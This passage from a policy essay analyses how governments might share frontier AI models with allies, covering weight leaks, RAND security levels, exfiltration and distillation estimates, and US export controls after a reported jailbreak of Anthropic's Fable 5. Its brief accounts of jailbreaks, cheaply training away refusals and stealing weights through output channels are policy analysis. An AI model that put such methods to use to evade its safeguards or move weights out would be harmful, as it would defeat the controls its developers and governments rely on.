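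These lags come from a period when several Chinese companies published strong models every few months. If those companies stopped, a closed model could stay ahead much longer, and a government that had shared the model's weights assuming a five-month lead would have given away more than it expected. The lead also starts earlier than these lags indicate, because developers can use a model privately before releasing it.

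### How a copy ages

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when the model was 64 days behind the frontier. On 3 December, 29 days later, Raschka counted 93 days, because a fixed copy falls one day further behind each day. In the meantime Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score on the index to 368, against 337 for K3.1 Pro. A recipient that wants to keep up needs newer weights, so the supplier keeps some influence over it.

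How much the lag between open and closed models matters depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on trends in the length of task that models can complete. According to the report, both kinds of model are good enough for work that would take a person under eight hours. An ally that wants translation, paperwork or routine programming could therefore use the same copy of the weights for a long time.

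Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that governments should judge a model's dangerous capabilities in absolute terms, because a system that can run a cyber campaign is a threat whether or not a better one exists. This argument is more convincing for pathogens than for cyberattacks. Defenders with newer models can find and fix software flaws that an attacker could otherwise find with an old model. Anthropic says that the organisations it let use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Each repair makes the old model a little less useful to an attacker, except against the many computers whose owners never install it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen does not become less useful in this way, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

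## How far can a supplier stop a shared model from spreading?

A supplier that hands over weights depends on the recipient to keep them secret for as long as the model could do harm. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, that may be many years. Meta and Mistral both entrusted weights to outsiders and publicly lost control of them.

### Leaks by approved recipients

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, about a week after the first requests came in, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link led to a BitTorrent download, in which people fetching a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so Meta had no central copy to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*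 called LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public at the time.

A Meta spokesperson defended the policy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the company had ended up worse off than if it had chosen either one, because the model was still fairly closed to ordinary people but open to "every malicious actor that seeks it out". In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to ask Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers use them there (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023).

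A leak from the French company Mistral is the nearest known case to an ally passing on a model. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a strong model of unknown origin on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. It was an old model that Mistral had watermarked and whose weights it had rounded to save space. Mensch did not ask for its removal, and only suggested in a comment that the poster "might consider attribution".

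Mistral could joke about the leak because it had better models on the way. But in early tests, the leaked model still matched or beat the best model Mistral had published openly, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

These leaks are a poor guide to how well a government would keep weights secret. The researchers who received Meta's model applied through an online form, and Mistral's customer was a business, whereas a defence ministry would vet the people it gave access to the weights. But vetting did not stop Snowden, who also acted without his employer's consent. Both leaks became known only because the leakers published the files, and an intelligence service that copied weights from an ally's data centre would keep the copying secret.

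The closest parallel from 2026 involved access to a model rather than its weights. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI. The group got answers from the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could end the breach by closing the account.

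### How well do the developers guard their own weights?

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and American national security officials, about how to protect weights from theft. It sorted attackers into five classes and described the security needed to stop each. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports 38 distinct ways to attack weights.

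| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, untargeted attacks | ordinary cloud security, access logs |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, disloyal employees | software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying; two independent layers of defence |
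| SL4 | most operations by leading state agencies | hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the strongest states | storage with no outside connection; eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, but SL4 covers ordinary operations and SL5 covers top-priority ones. The strongest states can mount more than a hundred ordinary operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A rival's attempt to steal the best model of its day would probably be top-priority. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and some of the experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder such attackers.

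Companies don't publish their security levels, so the evidence comes from outsiders' estimates. In September 2024 Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge wrote that no company met SL3 (Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with some well below that (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). In 2026 Attack Surface AI put the leading laboratories at roughly SL3. If these estimates are right, the laboratories have improved by about one level in two years and are still not secure against states.

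Companies' written commitments are not much of a guide to how well they would protect a shared model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies cover the security of weights. They include G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada, the kinds of companies that might run a shared model for an allied government. But a policy can be vague. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, points out that Google DeepMind's framework only recommends security levels, from about SL2 to about SL4 depending on what the model can do.

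The task force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It is meant to protect against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Companies have limited reason to pay for such defences, because each extra layer costs them more than the last while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues in its case for government help. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive announced in November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

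### Each copy is another site to defend

Good security at one site does not protect a copy kept at another. RAND makes this point about a single company's spare copies and recommends gathering them all on a few closely watched systems. Giving weights to five allies spreads copies across more sites instead. The calculation for many holders treated leaks as random accidents at each ally, but an intelligence service will look at all the sites and target the weakest.

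Under the SL5 draft, an ally would have to keep every system that touches the weights in what Thiergart and colleagues call a weight enclave, a part of a network with no connection to the outside world. An enclave may not extend beyond one facility. Staff work in pairs, the racks are shielded against eavesdropping on their radio emissions, and no program runs there until someone has tested and signed it. Sharing weights with five allies at this standard would require at least six enclaves, one for the supplier and one for each ally.

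The supplier would also have to trust more people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If the supplier and five recipients each gave access to 30 people, the total would be 180, and the supplier would have vetted only 30 of them.

The extra risk from sharing with an ally matters more when the supplier is more secure. Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year. Sharing them with an ally that has a 1 percent chance of losing its copy, because it keeps it in a secure military facility, raises the chance of a leak from either to only 10.9 percent. If the developer cuts its own risk to 1 percent and then shares with an ally at 3 percent, the combined risk rises from 1 to about 4 percent. While companies remain around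 SL3, the risk of a leak by the ally is therefore a weaker reason to refuse than it may seem, at least for allies whose intelligence agencies already run secure facilities. It becomes a stronger reason as developers improve their security.

### Hosted access

A supplier of hosted access can log requests, refuse suspicious ones, limit how much each account uses, and end the service, as the American government's order of June 2026 showed. Because the recipient never receives the model's weights, it cannot pass them on or remove the model's safety training.

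The machines holding the weights are vulnerable because they must exchange data with customers. RAND's experts did not think a company could use existing products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. An intruder who gets in still has to get a very large file out, so the higher security levels limit how much data can leave. The experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work.

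A rough calculation suggests that both sides were right, about different services. Suppose a closed model is as big as Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, and serves 10,000 agents that each write 100,000 tokens an hour. At about four bytes per token, the legitimate answers come to

10,000 × 100,000 × 4 = 4 billion bytes an hour.

A limit that lets those answers through would also let the whole file out in 390 hours, or about 16 days, if an intruder replaced the answers with pieces of the weights. Someone would notice the missing answers, but an intruder who used only a tenth of the traffic would still finish in less than six months. For a service with 100 agents, a limit set the same way would make the theft take about four and a half years, even if the intruder used all the traffic. Output limits therefore protect a model much better when a few ministries use it than when millions of customers do.

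Hosted access also has a drawback for the ally, because the supplier can read the ally's requests. A defence ministry that asks a foreign server about weaknesses in its own air defences reveals those weaknesses to the supplier.

### Distillation

Even when a model's weights stay secure, a rival can train its own model on the outputs, a process called distillation. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues say outputs also need SL5 protection. That protection makes sense for a model used only inside a laboratory, which is the main case they have in mind. But a supplier that offers allies hosted access necessarily gives them the model's outputs, and Thiergart has asked whether a laboratory at SL5 could keep serving a model at all.

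Collecting the answers is cheap. A million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost a rival 75,000 dollars at the 15 dollars per million tokens that hosted services charge for Kimi K3. Answers from a leading closed model might cost several times more, but still far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train one from scratch. RAND's benchmarks include a cap on how much each account can ask, but a rival can open a thousand accounts. Each account would then need to collect only 5 million tokens, about 50 hours' work for one of the agents in the earlier example, and would look like an ordinary busy customer.

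Developers make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers, because it teaches another model more than the answer alone does. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Xint reported in October 2026 in OpenAI's handling of compaction, the step that condenses a long session so that the model can continue it. The flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. The researchers were testing the system, so the finding is not evidence of a theft, but it does show that an ordinary software mistake can expose hidden traces.

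Distillation gives a rival less than the weights would. The rival needs a capable model of its own to start from and the chips to train it, and that model learns only the skills that the rival's questions bring out. A terrorist group could use stolen weights but would gain little from distillation. If a company already sells a model to the public, letting five allied governments use it adds almost nothing to the risk of distillation, because anyone who wants the answers can buy them. The added risk matters for models like Mythos Preview that only selected organisations can use.

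### Weights sealed in protected hardware

An ally that wants to run the model in its own data centre could receive encrypted weights while the supplier keeps the key. Some chips have a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. When such a chip starts up, it signs a report of exactly which software it is running, using a secret that the manufacturer built into it. If the report matches the approved software, the supplier sends the key. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area and lets only the model's answers out. If the key expires every month, the supplier can withdraw the model by not renewing the key.

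Confidential computing would turn a controlled copy into something close to hosted access on the ally's premises. The ally's requests could stay private, while its administrators and anyone who bribed them would find only an encrypted file. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this approach was the most promising next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for real use in mid-2024.

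As of March 2026, protected hardware still could not be relied on to stop an ally from copying a model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Chip makers also don't promise to resist physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank renting machines from a cloud company, but an ally owns the building, and its engineers can spend as long as they like with the hardware. Academic researchers have broken protected hardware in tests. A manufacturer can fix the flaw in later chips, but the fix doesn't protect weights that someone has already copied.

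An insider could also reveal the weights by combining operations that are each permitted. The supplier could prevent this by allowing only a few fixed programs, checked alone and in combination, but the ally could then do much less to adapt the model. Better protection has to be designed into the chips, which takes years, so a government planning to share a model in 2028 would need to be talking to chipmakers already.

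Belfield also describes locks on the chips themselves. A chip could need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working. It could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message quickly, since a signal takes longer to reach a chip that has been moved farther away. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip smuggled from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be far larger. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 16,000 kilometres takes about 80 milliseconds. A delay that long would make smuggling easy to detect, provided the chip still answers. None of these locks can stop a thief who has copied the weights off the chip from running them on other hardware.

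An ally might also refuse a chip that a foreign government can switch off. Drayson objected to the F-35 on the same grounds.

### A weaker copy or a marked one

A supplier can also accept that a shared model may leak and send a weaker version, so that a leak matters less. The weaker version may lack a skill, because the supplier left it out of training or sent a smaller or older model, or it may have the skill but refuse to use it. Both approaches work on a hosted service. Once a recipient holds the weights, only the missing skill is a real limit, because further training can remove refusals cheaply, as the 200-dollar experiment on Llama 2-Chat showed.

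OpenAI already varies its models in both ways, though in the opposite direction, by giving vetted users more. According to Attack Surface AI, it trained GPT-5.4 Cyber to be better at computer security than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and to refuse less. GPT-5.5 Cyber, which followed three weeks later, was mainly more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and not meant to be much more capable. If both ordinary versions leaked, the GPT-5.5 leak would therefore give away more of what OpenAI reserves for vetted users, because anyone could train away the refusals but would have to get the additional skill of GPT-5.4 Cyber from somewhere else.

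Rounding the weights is a poor way to weaken a model. The copy that leaked from Mistral was rounded, and it still did better in many tests than the models people could download legitimately. Other users soon circulated a version in a higher-precision number format, which cannot restore the lost detail but makes the model easier to train further.

A supplier can mark each copy of a model to identify whose copy has leaked, but the mark does not limit what the copy can do. To make the mark, the supplier changes many of the weights by amounts too small to affect the answers, in a different pattern for each recipient. Four bits are enough to tell sixteen allies apart, and a file with trillions of weights has plenty of room to hide them. Removing the mark is possible but takes effort. Two recipients who compared their copies could see where the patterns differ, and further training might blur the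 patterns.

The leaked LLaMA download reportedly contained a code identifying its recipient, which Meta had included to trace leaks. Days later the file was still available and Meta had taken no visible action, according to Analytics India Magazine. Mensch mentioned Mistral's watermark but did not say whether it had led the company to its customer. In both cases the mark could at most identify who leaked the model.

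Being able to identify which ally leaked a model could be enough to prevent some leaks, because the supplier can stop sending that ally new versions. Suppose that future versions are worth 100 to an ally. If the supplier has a 50 percent chance of tracing a leak, the ally expects to lose 50 by passing on its copy, so it will do so only for a favour worth more than 50. This works when the copy is likely to surface. If the ally gives it to a friendly intelligence service that shows it to nobody, the supplier's chance of finding out may be 5 percent, and a favour worth 6 is then enough. Marking also does little against theft, since the threat of losing new versions can't deter an ally from losing a copy without knowing it.

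### Licensed copies in an allied project

Belfield proposes that allies share models from the start. The United States, its allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and the leading companies would pool money for a very large computing cluster and train frontier models together. The plan borrows from the F-35 programme, in which partners got different amounts of technology depending on how much they paid. The cluster would be in the United States, and American agencies would run its security. The US government would make the final decisions, but allies could object or leave.

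Belfield compares two ways of giving the partners access to the finished model. The project could keep the model on the central cluster and let users in every participating country reach it over the internet, an option with less risk of theft and misuse. Or it could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve its own users. Transferring the weights would be faster and more efficient, and some partners may want them anyway. Inspectors would monitor the licence holders to check that they did not copy the model or train it to do dangerous things.

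Belfield compares supplying a model to licence holders with a central plant that enriches uranium slightly and ships it to power stations under IAEA inspection. The comparison helps show who would do what, but it makes the inspectors' job look easier than it would be. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the uranium to find out whether any is missing, but a licence holder that copies a model still has the whole model. Inspectors would therefore have to check what data leaves the building, who goes in, and whether the chips have run any unapproved software. Power-station uranium also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while the weights would work as they are. The closer equivalent to slightly enriched uranium would be a version of the model without the most dangerous capabilities.

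A joint project would also spread know-how, because allied engineers who helped to train the model would learn how to train the next one. Another RAND study extends the five security levels to this know-how and finds it much harder to contain than weights, because it is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Belfield acknowledges this risk, citing Klaus Fuchs, the British scientist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project. For security, Belfield ranks an allied project below a purely national one but above private companies.

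Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and believes the allies would have a clear lead because they make the most advanced chips. Licensed copies under inspection would be worth the effort if that lead were several years. But most recent measurements show leads of two to eight months, so an open-weight model as good as the shared one could be on Hugging Face before the inspectors had finished their first round of visits. Hosted access would then give the partners nearly the same benefit sooner, unless they want a model that Washington can't switch off.

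## How has the United States shared and withheld its strongest models?

Belfield's allied project is still a proposal. The United States has so far decided who may use its strongest models mainly through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. The Bureau has written one rule about copies of weights but has never enforced it. Its most drastic action, in June 2026, concerned hosted access to two models whose weights stayed on their developer's servers.

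### A rule for copies

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added model weights to the list of items that need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, cites warnings from American intelligence that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The control covered models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one.

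The Bureau sorted companies by the country of their headquarters. The table follows the law firm Gibson Dunn's analysis, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The chip cap is converted from the Bureau's measure of processing power, on which Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800.

| Tier | Countries | Weights of the strongest closed models | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
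| 1 | United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan | licence normally granted, and unnecessary if the storage site met security standards | almost unrestricted |
| 2 | most of the world, including Israel, Singapore and some NATO members | licence normally refused, though tier 1 companies could send weights to a secure site | about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | refused | refused, as before |

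Of the eight foreign countries that helped pay for the F-35's development, all but Turkey were in the first tier. Israel and Poland, which have bought the aircraft, were in the second. According to Gibson Dunn, American officials thought none of the second-tier governments controlled exports of chips and computing power strictly enough. The Bureau was therefore judging allies less by their friendliness than by q, the probability of onward transfer. Its officials had watched Chinese companies buy restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and they thought the same practice would be worse with weights, because a copy can be sent anywhere at once.

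The American government was prepared to let companies send copies of model weights to 18 allies, which is more than it ever offered for the F-35's source code. This only weakly supports the free-copy prediction, because the government was not sending any weights itself, and because no model reached the threshold when the rule came out, so the government gave up nothing by allowing it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, Commerce told its staff not to enforce it and promised to replace it. In one version of its press release, Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. Rozenshtein wrote that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order, dates the rescission to May 2025, but neither is quite right.

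A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce formally repealed it, which Commerce had not yet done. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced it. The control on weights was therefore law for 22 months, from 13 January 2025 to 19 November 2026, but had no practical force.

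The November rule also deleted the list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce can still stop a particular transfer by writing to the company, but it no longer has a standing control specific to weights. It did tighten its chip controls. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Bureau also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers them likely smuggling routes. By the end of 2026, the United States had detailed rules for computing power, which is rival and which officials can meter, but none specifically for model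 weights.

### The full American package

In place of the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting the "full AI technology stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

Models are on that list, but the wording leaves open whether a partner gets the weights to run on its own machines or only access over the internet. The plan also encouraged American developers to publish open-weight models, so some weights would go abroad in any case, but the strongest American models have stayed closed.

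In an arrangement between the two, an American company could build a data centre in the partner's country and run its closed model there. The weights would cross the border, but the company would keep control of them. The Diffusion Rule had allowed for this by letting first-tier companies send weights to secure sites in second-tier countries. The partner would get faster service and perhaps a promise that its data would stay in the country, but it would have no more power to keep the model running than any other customer. The supplier would take on the risk of theft or seizure that Aschenbrenner worried about in the Gulf.

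Chips have been the firmest part of the package in practice. Miller & Chevalier mention a July 2026 rule that gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment under the export regulations, the latest step in a relationship that began with G42's concessions over Nvidia processors. No comparable American rule sets terms for supplying a partner government with closed weights.

### The letter of 12 June

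Until June 2026, the administration had boasted of not restricting American AI exports, and foreign organisations were using Mythos Preview, the strongest model available. By June, the model's selected users included organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them power, water, health and communications providers scanning their own systems for weaknesses, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

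Early in June, Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 was built on Mythos and had guardrails that stopped it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology (Fortune, 2026). Guardrails work only to the extent that they resist jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to do what its developer trained or programmed it to refuse.

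A researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow, that it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities the government already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

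Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign national, anywhere, to use either of the company's two new models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might be researchers it needed to fix the problem. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic shut off both models for everybody and complained that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed available.

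The following Monday, the G7 leaders met for dinner in Evian, France. Several delegations raised the cut-off with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. They discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. A diplomatic source told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies. The European Union separately wanted access to Mythos to study its implications. All of this was about using models on American servers, and nothing in Reuters' account suggests that anyone asked for weights.

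On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, citing progress in daily talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that he had decided safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Entities on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had also considered "diversion risks", the export-control term for goods reaching someone other than the approved user. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing such models. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so the talks at Evian had not yet led to a foreign government being added to the list.

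The letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days foreigners could not legally use Fable 5, which had guardrails, while selected users could use Mythos 5, which did not. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### An export in which no weights move

When someone in Toronto used Fable 5, the Commerce Department treated this as an export of the model, even though the user only sent a question to a server and received an answer, and the weights did not move.

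It did so through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Nobody had previously used this authority against every foreigner in the world.

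The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One provision lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking skills gave the second ground some factual basis. But that ground is an odd reason to require licences for civilian users in countries such as Portugal, and the firm knew of no precedent for doing so.

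A harder question is whether access to a model is an export at all. American regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, as when an engineer shows a foreign colleague a restricted blueprint. But a user of Fable 5 never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the Bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the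 Bureau did not already have it.

Distillation is probably the government's best reply. If a rival can train a model on Fable 5's answers, access gives away part of what is in the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to machine code, the form of software that F-35 customers receive. A skilled programmer can work backwards from machine code towards the source code, but the regulations do not treat giving machine code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy seems right legally, but it is less convincing about the actual danger, because collecting answers for distillation is cheap.

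Rozenshtein suggested a theory that better fits the government's fears. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a working attack program written by the model might qualify. On that theory, Commerce could forbid Anthropic to send answers containing such programs abroad. It could forbid all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous requests from the rest, and whether they were too weak was in dispute.

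Commerce's procedure was also open to challenge. In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the legal requirements for interagency review and public notice before it treated the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on Commerce's legal theory, and another administration could try it.

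Existing export law suits copies much better than hosted access, since the weights are the real item of technology according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay. But the regulations exempt anything already published, so a developer that posts its weights publicly needs no licence. Under the June theory, a developer does need one if it keeps its weights at home and lets users in Canada query the model. The government was therefore strictest about the form of sharing that gives away least. Reddie attributes this to governments' inability to contain a model once its weights are public. That is a good reason not to try to control weights after publication, but it doesn't help a government that would have objected to publishing them.

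### Approved lists

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI had received no export order, but it limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks.

Anthropic had been choosing the users of its Mythos models through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar one called Daybreak. By mid-July both lists needed government approval under an official programme called Gold Eagle, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House described participation as voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC, which broke the story, that it was not.

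The legal framework looks voluntary. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and to work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. But when Representative Ami Bera asked at a budget hearing in July whether the government could make the next company cooperate, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had already switched off its two newest products, so other companies would have recognised this as a warning.

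Kessler also defended the June letter. He would not confirm a report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. CAISI, which is outside the Bureau and also tests Chinese models, did that evaluation. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and said that no review was required.

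Members of both parties were unhappy with this. Representative Pramila Jayapal considered the enforcement ad hoc, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier models, but he doubted that more regulation means more security. The lack of rules affects allies as well as companies. A government that relies on a hosted American model can plan around a published regulation, but it cannot know about a confidential letter until the service stops.

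In August the administration worked out a voluntary scheme for testing models' cyber capabilities before release. Tech Brew reported that the scheme covers only closed models. One likely reason is that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so reviewing those safeguards would achieve little. Testing what the model can do would still be useful, because a government's objections can have an effect only before the weights are published.

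### Britain's testers

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading companies have let it test their models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold each model from the institute until the American government had tested it. The news came out on the 24th, two days after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. A senior official said that American systems had to be secure before the models went to partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

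Anthropic had apparently already complied. Its newest model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of American organisations, and the company said it was working with the government to add more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

Giving an allied government's testers access to a hosted model is one of the most limited forms of sharing. The British institute's staff are vetted, its findings help the developer, and it could not have copied the model. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule put Britain in its first tier, which would have allowed American companies to send it the weights themselves.

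By 11 October the administration had reversed its request and developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on a report in the Telegraph.

### What was the government guarding?

The June order may have had little to do with keeping American models exclusive. Officials could have feared a jailbreak and used the most readily available law. The motive matters because better guardrails would remove a fear of jailbreaks but would not make a government more willing to share its lead. If the aim was exclusivity, an American government that won't let an ally's testers use a model for a few weeks seems very unlikely to give that ally the weights.

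The jailbreak explanation is the stronger one for the June order. The order came soon after Amazon's warning and ended 18 days later, after talks about safeguards. America's lead over other countries can't have changed much in that time. The models' return also fits this explanation. Mythos 5, which had the stronger hacking skills, returned first, to users the government could name. Fable 5 waited because its users were the general public and its safety depended on the guardrails. A government protecting its most valuable capability would have brought Fable 5 back first.

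The ban applied only to foreigners, but this is weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because export law gives Commerce no power over an American using an American product at home. Even an official worried about misuse by anyone, Americans included, would have had to write an export-control order that looked like an attempt to keep the model from the rest of the world.

Hostility to Anthropic is a third possible motive. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a quarrel over military uses of its models. Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government took no action against GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said the same jailbreak worked on that model. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme national-security hawkishness. Hostility may explain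 why the government acted so abruptly against Anthropic, but not why officials were vetting OpenAI's partners two weeks later.

None of this explains the September policy. Nobody suggested that the British institute would jailbreak a model and attack American companies with it. The official gave the reason that American systems should be safe first, which amounts to a short period of exclusivity for a defensive purpose. This has some logic, because every additional organisation that learns of a flaw before the owners repair it might leak it. But the policy makes British hospitals wait behind American ones, and British flaws are just as open to attack in the meantime. In the supplier's inequality, this lowers A, the gain from having stronger partners, to protect an E that lasts only weeks.

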